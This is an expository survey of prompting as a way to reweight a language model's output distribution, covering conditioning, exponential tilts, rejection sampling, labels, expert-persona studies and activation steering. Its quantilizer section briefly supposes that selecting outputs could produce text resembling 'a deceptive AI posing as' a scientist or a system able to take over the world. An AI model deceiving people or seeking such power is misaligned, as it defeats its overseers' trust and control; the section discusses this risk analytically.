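# Prompting as a way to reweight a language model's output distribution, and its limits

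## What it means to reweight a model's outputs

A large language model computes, for any stretch of text, the probability of each possible next piece of text. Multiplying those probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole, so the model in effect assigns a probability to everything it could write from a given starting point. Together, these probabilities are its output distribution. Someone chatting with a model sees one sample from this distribution at a time. A user who wants something the model seldom writes, such as a molecule with a particular property or a test file for an obscure part of a database, needs a distribution that makes it more probable.

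Reweighting means changing those probabilities according to a stated rule. The easiest way to change them is through the prompt, the text the model is given before it starts to write. People add headers, worked examples and role descriptions to prompts in the hope of getting outputs the model would otherwise rarely produce. It is harder to tell whether the resulting change follows a rule that could have been written down beforehand, and asking that question precisely requires some terminology.

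### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "northern" may be the token "north" followed by the token "ern". Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, according to Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, the logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities, and the sampler draws one token at random in those proportions. The new token joins the text and the computation runs again. For a prompt s and an output x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the output is therefore a product, which *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) takes as its definition of a prompted model:

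p(x | s) = p(x₁ | s) · p(x₂ | s, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | s, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If "north" has probability 0.1 and "ern" then has probability 0.3, "northern" has probability 0.03.

Real output distributions are too large to print, so this example uses a small one. Suppose a model, from some starting point, can produce only four outputs: A with probability 0.60, B with 0.30, C with 0.08 and D with 0.02. The user wants only C or D.

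Temperature is the oldest control over such a distribution. The sampler divides every logit by a number T before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 2, the four outputs have probabilities of about 0.44, 0.31, 0.16 and 0.08. C and D together rise from 0.10 to 0.24, but B also rises slightly, and C goes from four times as likely as D to twice as likely. As T increases, the distribution approaches an even split among all four outputs, so C and D together never get more than half the total.

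Developers are also losing temperature as a control. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit temperature, along with top_p and top_k, two settings that restrict sampling to the more likely tokens. The same models return an error if a developer prefills the answer by writing its opening words. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that parameter support differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Gemini's reasoning models accept a temperature setting but silently ignore it, according to *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a page in the documentation for the web framework Nette. Users of these services therefore have to rely mostly on the prompt to reweight outputs.

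### Base models, tuned models and prompts

Developers build a language model in stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats a base model as a distribution over responses given a prompt. Given the first half of a recipe, a base model will tend to continue with the second half. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because questions sometimes appear in lists. Further training on following instructions and acting as an assistant turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in familiar chatbots. This training changes the probabilities of different responses but not the mechanism for sampling them. The tuned model's probabilities no longer reflect how often a kind of text appears in ordinary writing, so a finding about one kind of model may not hold for the other.

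A prompt is a fixed sequence of tokens placed in front of the output. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard tokens, which come from the vocabulary and can be typed by anyone, from soft tokens, which are arbitrary vectors that only someone with access to the network's inputs can supply. Both kinds leave the network's weights unchanged, but every next-token probability depends on the prompt.

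Strictly speaking, every prompt already conditions the model. A prompt s gives p(x | s), the distribution over continuations of a text that begins with s, but the user wants p(x | c), where c is a property of the output itself. Typing "write only C or D" adds those words to s, and the effect on the probabilities of A and B depends on how the model has learned to continue such requests. *Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints* (2024) makes the same distinction between putting the constraints into the prompt as ordinary language and altering the model's probabilities so that texts that satisfy the constraints become more likely.

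Some output distributions can't be produced by any prompt. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, with a random bias for each sequence's coin, and then searched for prefixes that would make a network predict flips from a chosen target distribution well. If the target is a single coin with bias 0.2, theory guarantees that a long enough prefix of ordinary flips will work, because it narrows the network's estimate to that bias. At a length of six, soft tokens did better than the best hard ones. No prefix, hard or soft, worked for an even mixture of a 0.2 coin and a 0.8 coin, because each added flip pushes the estimate towards one bias and this target requires the estimate to stay split between two. These networks weren't language models, so the experiment shows that unreachable targets exist but not which ones matter for a chatbot.

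A change of prompt can be described as multiplying the probability of each output by some factor. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) calls the resulting change in a model's distribution a "prompt shift" and measures it as a response's log-probability under the new prompt minus its log-probability under the old one. This difference is the logarithm of that response's factor. The targets below are rules for what these factors should be.

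### Two targets

Conditioning keeps the outputs that meet a condition c and rescales them to add to one:

p(x | c) = p(x) / p(c) if x meets c, and 0 otherwise

Here p(c) is the total probability that the original distribution gives to outputs meeting c. In the miniature example it is 0.10, so C and D each grow tenfold, to 0.80 and 0.20, and A and B fall to zero. C remains four times as likely as D. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) mentions a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. Conditioning removes every text that contains a curse and leaves the others in their old proportions. Lipkin and colleagues use these preserved proportions to distinguish real conditioning from other ways of producing acceptable text.

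Many wishes are matters of degree, and for these the usual target is the exponential tilt. It needs a reward r(x), a number that measures how good each output is, and a positive constant β that sets how strongly the reward counts:

p_β(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, which makes the new probabilities add to one. If the wanted outputs, C and D, have a reward of 1 and A and B have a reward of 0, the probability of getting C or D rises from 0.10 to 0.23 at β = 1 and to 0.86 at β = 0.25. C stays four times as likely as D because equal rewards give equal multipliers. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches p conditioned on the output being C or D. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out this limit in detail for yes-or-no rewards.

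Unequal rewards should change the odds. For example, if D earned a reward of 2 and C earned 1, then at β = 1 the odds of C to D would fall from 4:1 to about 1.5:1.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines temperature and tilt in a single expression. In the symbols above, it is p(x)^α · exp(r(x)/β), rescaled. The exponent α is an inverse temperature. It flattens or sharpens the model's existing distribution and carries no information about which outputs the user wants. A negative α reverses the model's ranking of outputs. In the miniature, α = −1 with no reward gives C and D a combined probability of 0.93, but D is now four times as likely as C.

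Conditioning and the tilt are both cases of the form p(x)φ(x)/Z, where φ is any non-negative weight on whole outputs. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) use this form to describe a base model's responses to a prompt, and point out that Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens, so nobody can compute the target distribution directly.

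### Measuring the distance

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are, such as those of a prompted model and its target. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The TV between the original miniature and the conditioned one is 0.90.

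KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, is an average log ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and its value depends on the order of the two distributions. From the conditioned miniature to the original it is log 10, or 2.30 nats, because conditioning makes each surviving output exactly ten times more likely. In the opposite direction it is infinite, because the original gives A and B positive probability and the conditioned version gives them none. Dymetman stresses that this affects every ordinary language model. Exponentiated logits are never exactly zero, so a prompted model always leaves some probability on unwanted texts, and its KL divergence to a conditioned target is infinite however good the prompt is.

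With KL in hand one can say why these targets, among all the distributions that favour C and D, deserve the attention. Conditioning is the distribution closest to the original, in the sense of the smallest KL(q‖p), among all distributions q confined to the wanted outputs. The tilt strikes a balance. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves this with an identity (its own β is the inverse of the one used above) that holds for any candidate q:

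average reward under q − β · KL(q‖p) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖p_β)

The left side is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original distribution. On the right, only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q is the tilted distribution and negative otherwise. So the tilted distribution is the only one that maximizes the left side, which is also why reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains the model toward it.

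### One prompt against its target

Suppose a user's prompt asks for C or D, and the model then outputs A with probability 0.20, B with 0.10, and C and D with 0.35 each. The table compares this distribution with the conditioned target and with a tilt with β of about 0.33, the value at which C and D also have a combined probability of 0.70.

| | Original | Conditioned | Tilted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
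| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| C and D together | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Odds of C to D | 4:1 | 4:1 | 4:1 | 1:1 |
| TV to the conditioned target | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

By the usual standard of prompting this is a success, since the user now gets something useful seven times in ten instead of once. But it approximates conditioning poorly. Conditioning would multiply the probabilities of C and D by the same factor, whereas the prompt multiplied C by about 4.4 and D by 17.5, changing the odds of C to D from 4:1 to 1:1. Of the 0.45 total variation distance from the target, 0.30 comes from the probability still on A and B, which the tilt also leaves there. The other 0.15 comes from the wrong balance between C and D.

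Three questions follow, and they apply to any method that claims to reweight a model:

- How much probability do the wanted outputs gain?
- Do the relative odds among the wanted outputs match the target?
- How much probability stays on unwanted outputs?

When each output either meets a condition or fails it, the probability of meeting it determines both how much a prompt has helped and the share of outputs that still fail. For rare outputs, these two measures can give very different impressions. A prompt that raises the probability from one in a thousand to one in twenty has multiplied it by fifty, but 95% of outputs still fail.

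A theorem in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) splits the distance from a conditioned target into a leakage term, which depends only on how much probability falls outside the wanted set, and a shape term, which compares the relative odds inside it. For the prompt above, the KL divergence from the target to the prompted model is 0.55 nats, of which 0.36 is leakage and 0.19 is shape. In a toy example from Dymetman with five outputs, three of them valid, the distribution with the higher success rate is farther from the conditioned target. It puts 0.98 of its probability on valid outputs but 0.88 on a single one of them, and its TV to the target is 0.54. The other distribution puts 0.93 on valid outputs, in the right proportions, and its TV is 0.07.

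The 1:1 odds are wrong only relative to a target fixed in advance. A user who valued D well above C might welcome them, and the tilt produces exactly these odds for some choice of rewards. Without a fixed target, the second question has no answer.

### The exact method and its price

Rejection sampling is a simple way to condition a model exactly. You draw outputs from the model, discarding each one that doesn't meet the condition c, until one does. The accepted outputs follow p(x | c) because the check removes every output that fails the condition without changing the relative probabilities of the rest.

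If the condition holds with probability p, this method needs 1/p draws on average, which is 10 for C or D and 50 for D alone. About a third of the time, ten draws in a row will all miss C and D. Lipkin and colleagues relate the number of draws to the KL divergence from the conditioned distribution to the original. This divergence is −log p, so the expected number of draws grows exponentially with it, and a condition that holds once in a million texts takes a million draws on average. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) adds that no number of draws is certain to be enough, and that the problem is worst for patterns that are unlikely under the model, which are the ones people most need help with.

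Such rates are common in practice. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports acceptance rates below 1% in many structured domains. Its experiments, all on instruction-tuned models, included writing test files for a database engine. In some cases, an improved form of rejection sampling that never repeats a known failure still rejected more than 99% of its samples after 1,000 tries. The paper's method also rules out every neighbouring continuation that is bound to fail, which lowered the rejection rate to 70–95% after 100 samples while keeping the sampling exact. Blocking forbidden tokens one at a time as the model writes takes even less computation, but it distorts the relative probabilities of the texts that remain.

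A prompt can be combined with a filter that discards unwanted outputs. In the example, the prompt reduces the average number of draws needed to get C or D from 10 to 1.4, and the filter removes any A or B that remains. However, the accepted outputs are half C and half D, while the target has four C's for every D. Filtering doesn't correct this ratio. Restoring 4:1 would require weighting each sample by how far the prompt had over- or under-produced it. Detecting the error can also take many samples, because the correct ratio comes from the original model, which rarely produces the wanted outputs. A thousand unprompted draws in the example would contain about twenty D's. Getting twenty copies of an output with a probability of one in a hundred thousand would take about two million draws.

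## Prompts that label the wanted text

The simplest structured prompt is a label, a few words before the output that identify the kind of text. It may be a star rating, a date, a byline or a role such as "you are an experienced cardiologist". The idea makes most sense for a base model. In ordinary writing, the top of a document carries information about the rest, so a model trained to predict the rest should have learned what tends to follow "Rating: 5/5" or "First published in 1880". If excellent texts carry some label more often than other texts, putting that label in the prompt should make excellent texts more probable.

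### How far a label moves the odds

If a model has learned perfectly how a label is used, Bayes' rule gives the size of the label's effect. Suppose one text in 1,000 is excellent, and the label appears on 40% of excellent texts and 2% of the rest, making it 20 times as common on excellent ones. In a million texts, 400 of the 1,000 excellent ones carry the label, and so do 19,980 of the other 999,000. The label therefore raises the chance of an excellent text from 0.1% to about 2%.

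Only the ratio of 20 affects the odds that a text is excellent, raising them from 1:999 to 20:999. Even odds would require a label 999 times as common on excellent texts as on ordinary ones, so at most one ordinary text in 999 could carry it. Few labels are that reliable, since people who write mediocre reports also call themselves experts.

If a text's chance of carrying the label depends only on whether it is excellent, the label acts as an exponential tilt. When excellent texts are 20 times as likely as others to carry the label, β is about 0.33. This is nearly the same tilt as in the four-output example above, which raised the wanted outputs from 10% to 70%. If only 0.1% of outputs are excellent to begin with, the same tilt leaves 98% of outputs outside the wanted set, and the total variation distance to the conditioned target is 0.98. The label still helps someone who filters the outputs,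 because the average number of draws per excellent text falls from 1,000 to 51.

Stacking labels helps if they are independent, meaning that among excellent texts, and also among ordinary ones, the presence of one label doesn't change the chance of finding the others. Two independent labels of this strength would raise the chance of excellence to 29%, and three would raise it to 89%. In practice, "award-winning" and "by a leading authority" tend to appear on the same pages, so the second adds much less than the first. Labels also depend on things besides quality. Academic titles are common on papers and rare on novels, so a byline with "Professor" in it favours excellent papers over excellent novels.

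### What fixed tokens can't express

In 2022 Adam Jermyn, who writes about AI safety, described a more general limit. A prompt only fixes known tokens in certain positions, whereas a condition can be any fact about a text, for example that its seventh and twelfth tokens match. In his account, sampling under a prompt is easy, and people roughly understand what a prompt does, because the model predicts the rest of a text in which those tokens appear. But many useful conditions concern the whole text, such as "people will rate this as positive" or "this never involves violence", and no choice of fixed tokens is equivalent to them.

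Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training, doesn't have this restriction. It can target the exponential tilt, whose reward may depend on any property of the text. It can also imitate a prompt, using a reward that adds a large amount for each token that matches the prompt. Jermyn argued that fine-tuning can therefore, in principle, reach every condition that a prompt can, and any other condition within the model's support, meaning the texts to which the model already gives some probability.

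Jermyn's example of a condition that is hard in practice is a text that begins with the factorisation of a large composite number. Such texts exist, and anyone can check one by multiplying the factors. But a user who doesn't know the factors can't put them in a prompt, and fine-tuning has nothing to reward until the model happens to produce a correct text. Jermyn concluded that fine-tuning works best for properties that are easy to check and not too rare in the starting distribution. He added that a prompt can first make such texts more common. In the calculation above, adding the label would make rewards about twenty times as frequent.

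Jermyn also warned that a reward may imply a condition nobody intended. A tilt has the form of a Bayesian update, so rewarding positive sentiment amounts to giving the model evidence that positive texts are more common than it had learned, without indicating why. People might be kinder than the training data suggested, in which case stories about people helping one another should become more probable. Or the law might restrict what anyone may write, in which case those stories could become less probable, because such a world might have little social trust. The reward is consistent with both explanations, and Jermyn thought it dangerous that nobody can tell beforehand which one the model will generalize from. Labels are ambiguous in the same way, since "Rating: 5/5" is evidence of good writing and also of a website with generous reviewers.

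One commenter replied that prompting and fine-tuning differ only in degree. A prompt that announces a chess game does tend to produce chess, and prompt tuning, which trains soft tokens, had matched fine-tuning on large models. Jermyn gave up the chess example but kept the one about violence. He answered that trained soft tokens don't fix any word of the text, so prompt tuning is closer to fine-tuning than to ordinary prompting. The commenter still wanted to know why tokens that don't have to come from the vocabulary could impose conditions that ordinary tokens can't, when the model receives both kinds in the same way.

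Jermyn is right that a prompt can't condition a model exactly, but fine-tuning can't either, because a fine-tuned model's token probabilities never reach zero. As the commenter points out, the practical question is how much probability each method leaves on violent texts. Genewein and colleagues' results with coin-flip networks do suggest that some limits on prefixes are absolute, because even soft tokens failed to produce a mixture of two coins.

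### Labels for an unusually able author

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considered what happens when the label describes a very capable author. He used Jessica Taylor's idea of a quantilizer, which takes a base distribution of outputs that people consider normal, an ordering of those outputs from worst to best, and a fraction q. It returns a random output from the best fraction q of the distribution. With q = 0.1 it samples from the top tenth, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer, which always picks the best output it can find.

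Quantilizing means conditioning on an output being in the top fraction q, so it multiplies the probability of any output by at most 1/q. If one output in a million is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 raises the chance of catastrophe to at most one in a thousand, while a maximizer has no such bound. One commenter pointed out that the guarantee also needs a limit on how much worse each action can be than it looks. Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist.

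The method depends on a trustworthy base distribution. Jermyn proposed a model trained on human writing, with a prompt in which a good person describes how they intend to do a task. Even this could go wrong, because the prompt also fits an author who only believes they are good. A single sample would be about as capable as a random good person, so it would be very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

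Changing the label to "a good and extremely capable person" should produce work at the top of human performance. In his view, it also makes a bad outcome more likely. The model might write as a biologist whose beneficial invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. Drawing many samples and keeping the best (see "Sampling with explicit weights") strengthens both effects. The selected text might resemble the work of a biologist more able than any now alive, or of a deceptive AI posing as one.

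Jermyn concluded that quantilizers add little, because whatever makes one more powerful than the underlying model also makes it more dangerous. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 also needs about 1,000 samples to gain ten bits of selection, and he thought a larger model or longer training would probably be a better use of the computation. If it ranked texts by quality, that quantilizer would return only the excellent texts of the earlier example, whereas the label alone produces them 2% of the time.

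The argument is not backed by an experiment, and commenters questioned its terms. One said that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than maximizers, not safer than generative models, and that unsafe training data is a bigger worry than the statistical trade-off. Another observed that the problem becomes trivial if the training data includes rewards, because a user can then condition on a reward in the top 5%, and the reward label serves as the quantilizer. The same commenter suggested feeding the model's outputs back into its training, so that the standard of "pretty good" research would rise over time. Jermyn thought this was better than asking for superhuman work directly, but he still worried that a gradual path could end at a dangerous model.

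### Training a model to read and write labels

Labeling the wanted text assumes that the model has learned to use the label as the user intends. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, a forum post from 2026, proposes to train for that directly. Its main example is a request for news articles from 2030. Someone who asks a chatbot for these can't tell whether the result extrapolates from real news, borrows from science fiction or merely reflects training to sound helpful and plausible. The output of a base model given a prompt with a header is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the header's layout and on what the header leaves out.

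The post suggests training on triples of a text, a query and an answer. Some queries ask for metadata, such as the text's date or author. Swapping the text and the answer produces examples that go from a date to a text of that date. A user could then specify "news article" and "2030" as separate facts. But the post notes that no training text comes from 2030, so the user still wouldn't know how the model generalizes to that year.

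Duderstadt and Helm (2026) built TLM-1, a model that uses special tokens as date labels. The learned representations of those tokens lie along a curve that follows the order of the dates. Their method of querying the model uses Bayes' rule to separate changes in the language from several sources of anachronism. Dated output is hard to check because people are poor at dating short passages. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) therefore trained a classifier on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to judge the output of prompts made of period prose.

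Training in both directions doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions in one direction will agree with those in the other. Suppose authors A and B are equally common, and the model gives a certain passage four times as much probability when writing as A as when writing as B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A wrote the passage is then 0.8. If the model answers 0.99 when asked who wrote it, it recognizes features of A's style that it doesn't reproduce when it writes. The post proposes penalizing the KL divergence between the direct answer and the one computed with Bayes' rule, which also requires the model to learn a prior over unlabelled texts. It illustrates the problem with an anecdote about Claude, a tuned model. The author's brother uploaded some of his emails so that Claude could learn his style. Claude described them as "clear, concise, professional language" and, working from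 that description, wrote emails that didn't sound like him.

A commenter objected that some answers can't be inverted. For example, a model given the date 10 January 2026 can write that the day is a Saturday and the moon is in its last quarter, but nobody could recover the date from those words. This doesn't rule out the proposal, because Bayes' rule only requires the model to spread its probability over all the dates that fit, and there are about two a year.

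Using several labels at once is harder, because knowing how texts vary with date and how they vary with type isn't enough to determine how they vary with both. Stacking labels for quality has the same difficulty. The post therefore proposes training on many combinations of labels. It also says the model should infer nothing from which labels are missing. Otherwise, if most texts with a named author in the training data are academic papers, an author's name alone could produce academic prose. An author's name may also be too coarse a label. One person replied to *dream truth and good*, an earlier sketch of the idea, that their journal papers, blog posts and tweets all differ in ways that one fixed representation per author would miss.

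### Tests of expert roles

The most common label is the expert role. Researchers ran several controlled tests of it in 2025 and 2026, all on tuned models, where "you are an expert" works as an instruction as well as a description of the text. These tests therefore don't show how "written by an expert" affects a base model's output.

The broadest test of correctness is *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which gave nine instruction-tuned models 27 tasks with checkable answers, totalling more than 21,000 questions. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, an expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of tasks when the prompt named an expert in each question's subfield. Gemma-2-27B got significantly worse on 22% of tasks with very narrow experts, twice as many as it improved on.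 Averaged over models and tasks, a fixed role such as "expert in math" had no significant effect. The models ran at temperature zero, so these figures measure the role's effect on the single answer each model gave and give little information about the rest of the distribution.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the role puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. Their six models were instruction-tuned or distilled from a reasoning model, and "base model" in their paper means a tuned model without a role. Their results by subject also differ from those of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who found that expert personas helped, or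 at least did no harm, in history but didn't help in physics and engineering. On a separate set of open-ended questions, Hu and colleagues found gains in science and engineering and a small loss in the humanities, though a language model scored those answers for general quality.

Roles more clearly affect the kind of answer a model gives. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, a tuned model, 1,140 open-ended questions and had a second model score the answers blind on a five-point scale. They compared answers given with no role, a generic expert role, and a more specific role that a retrieval system chose for each question.

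| | No role | Generic expert | Role chosen for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six measures | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The chosen role made answers deeper but less clear, which the average score does not show. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the question. The role scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) but lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44).

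Assigning a role can make a model's answers more expert but less likely to meet other conditions in the same prompt. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared real requests in which users had assigned a role with versions that left the role out. Both versions carried the same checkable constraints, such as a required number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. Across eight tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the role cut strict compliance by 17 to 30 percentage points. The odds of compliance fell to about an eighth of their level without the role, and longer answers don't explain the drop. Expert depth rose in seven of the eight models, by up to 20 points. The evidence on correctness is weaker, because the direction of the effect depended on which model judged the answers.

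When Hu and colleagues gave their models the role of a safety monitor, the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. This roughly doubles the odds of a refusal, as would a label that is twice as common on refusals as on other responses. The comparison is loose because the rates are averages over many different requests. Still, a label of that strength would raise the probability of a wanted output from one in a thousand to only about one in five hundred.

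If roles worked purely as labels, irrelevant details should have no effect, and an expert in the right field should beat an expert in the wrong one. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested both predictions. Adding a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy on average, and by almost 30 points in the worst case. Their robustness score uses the worst result among twelve names or six colours, which exaggerates how often such details do harm, but the average loss doesn't depend on that choice. Experts in the right field, a related field and an unrelated field performed about equally well on most tasks, and each step closer to the right field added only 0.2 points. In the two reasoning-distilled models that Hu and colleagues tested, every role improved the scores for reasoning, coding and science, and a matching expert did no better than a random one.

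## Prompts full of examples, compared with activation steering

Worked examples can give the model many pieces of evidence about the text to come, while a label gives it only one. Someone who wants reviews sorted into unusual categories can put fifty sorted reviews in the prompt, followed by a new one, and the model will tend to continue the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the prompt while its weights stay the same. Each example works somewhat like an additional label, so it may be possible to calculate how many examples a given shift in the output distribution requires.

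In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) derived and tested a formula that covers both prompts full of examples and activation steering. Activation steering changes a model's outputs by altering numbers inside the network instead of the text it reads. In their account, each method adds a separate amount to the same sum.

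### How the evidence adds up

Suppose a model can answer in keeping with a concept c, such as "this speaker loves science", or in keeping with its complement c′, which covers everything else. After the model has read a set of examples x, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior log odds, the model's leaning before any examples, and the second is the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a concept loses likelihood in proportion to the number of examples that contradict it. Every example in their persona prompts agrees with c and contradicts c′, so N examples should supply N equal units of evidence.

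Real models learn more slowly than this. Earlier studies found that a model's loss on the nth example, the negative log probability it gives to the correct answer, falls towards a floor roughly as 1/n^α. The sum of these terms over N examples grows as N^(1−α), which the formula uses in place of N. With α = 0, every example counts in full. The larger α is, the less later examples add, much as "by a leading authority" adds little to a prompt that already contains "award-winning". The researchers estimate α from the model's behaviour, so the formula describes the slowdown without explaining it.

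A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it has a long vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. To make a steering vector, researchers typically run the model on texts that show some trait and on texts that don't, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. They then multiply this vector by a strength m and add it to the activations at that layer while the model runs.

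Bigelow and colleagues explain the effect with the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, nearly perpendicular to the directions of other concepts, and that the log odds of the concept rise in proportion to how far the activation extends along it. Moving the activation a fixed distance in that direction therefore adds a fixed amount to the log odds, whatever the prompt was. A change in the prior would do the same. Putting the parts together gives the full model:

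log odds of c = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ scales the effect of the examples. As the log odds L rise steadily, the probability 1/(1 + e^(−L)) follows an S-shaped curve that stays close to zero for a long stretch, climbs quickly through one half and then levels off near one.

### The price of a rare concept

If a concept has prior odds of 1:999 and each effective example doubles the odds, ten doublings multiply them by 1,024 and make them about even. This takes 10 examples if the evidence adds up fully. If α = 0.5, N examples count as only √N effective examples, so it takes about 100.

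The table uses α = 0.5. Its last column adds a steering vector strong enough to multiply the odds by 16, which equals four doublings.

| Examples in the prompt | Effective examples | Probability of the concept | Probability with steering added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 16 | 4 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 36 | 6 | 6% | 51% |
| 64 | 8 | 20% | 80% |
| 100 | 10 | 51% | 94% |
| 144 | 12 | 80% | 98% |

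The steering vector raises the probability by 1.5 percentage points when the prompt has no examples and by 60 points when it has 64. It changes the log odds by the same amount in both cases, but a given change in log odds moves the probability much further when the odds are near even.

Small edits to a prompt can have large effects for the same reason. If every example counts in full, the first one raises the probability of this concept from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the tenth raises it from 34% to 51%. A user who tried one, two and four examples would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that examples don't work for this task.

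Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the concept becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(b + a·m)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Because of the exponent, rare concepts need many more examples. At α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a concept with a prior of one in a million needs twenty doublings instead of ten, and therefore about 400 examples instead of 100. That is still far fewer than the million draws rejection sampling would need on average per success.

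### Testing the formula on tuned models

Bigelow and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the tests on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. In most tasks, they asked the model whether a given statement was something it would say, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the logits. Each persona had 1,000 such questions. The prompts contained 0 to 128 answered examples, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 random prompts for each combination of example count and steering strength.

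The five main personas were ones that tuned models rarely adopt, such as a speaker who believes life has no meaning. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an answer matching the persona followed the predicted S-shaped curve. Positive steering shifted the curve towards fewer examples, and negative steering towards more.

For each model and persona, the researchers fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α while leaving out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, then predicted the results at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, averaged across the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula also predicted the crossover point N* well, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave the same overall fit but took on the personas after only a few examples.

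Harmless traits such as an interest in science or music behaved similarly from a higher starting point. The correlation for this group was lower, at 0.87. This may be partly because there is less variation for the formula to predict when a model already says "Yes" to most questions about enjoying music.

The researchers also tested the formula on a sentiment task, which didn't involve personas. The model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the researchers had rotated the labels so that each stood for a different sentiment. For example, a sentence about rising profits might be labelled "Neutral". The steering vector pointed from the ordinary labelling towards the rotated one. The model needed many more examples than it did for the personas, presumably because it had to override what the words mean. The correlation on held-out strengths was 0.96.

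These correlations show that examples and steering combine as the formula predicts, but not that anyone could work out in advance how many examples a new task will need. The four numbers came from the same task, and most of the held-out strengths lay between strengths used in the fit. The formula also describes averages over 100 prompts, so a particular set of examples may do better or worse. Finally, when much of a curve lies close to zero or one, correlation can be high despite errors in the predictions.

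The additive pattern holds only for moderate steering. On Llama it held for strengths between −3 and 3 for some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Beyond those ranges the answers moved towards chance, even after long prompts. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

The tests also don't show how quickly examples work on a base model, although a fixed set of examples can make a base model answer like an assistant (see "Prompting a base model to answer like a tuned assistant"). In a tuned model, b reflects the later training as well as ordinary text. Training that discourages a persona lowers its prior, so the prompt needs more examples to bring the persona back.

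### Why examples reweight concepts and not outputs

In the Bayesian account, the probability of an output y after a prompt x is a sum over concepts:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x)

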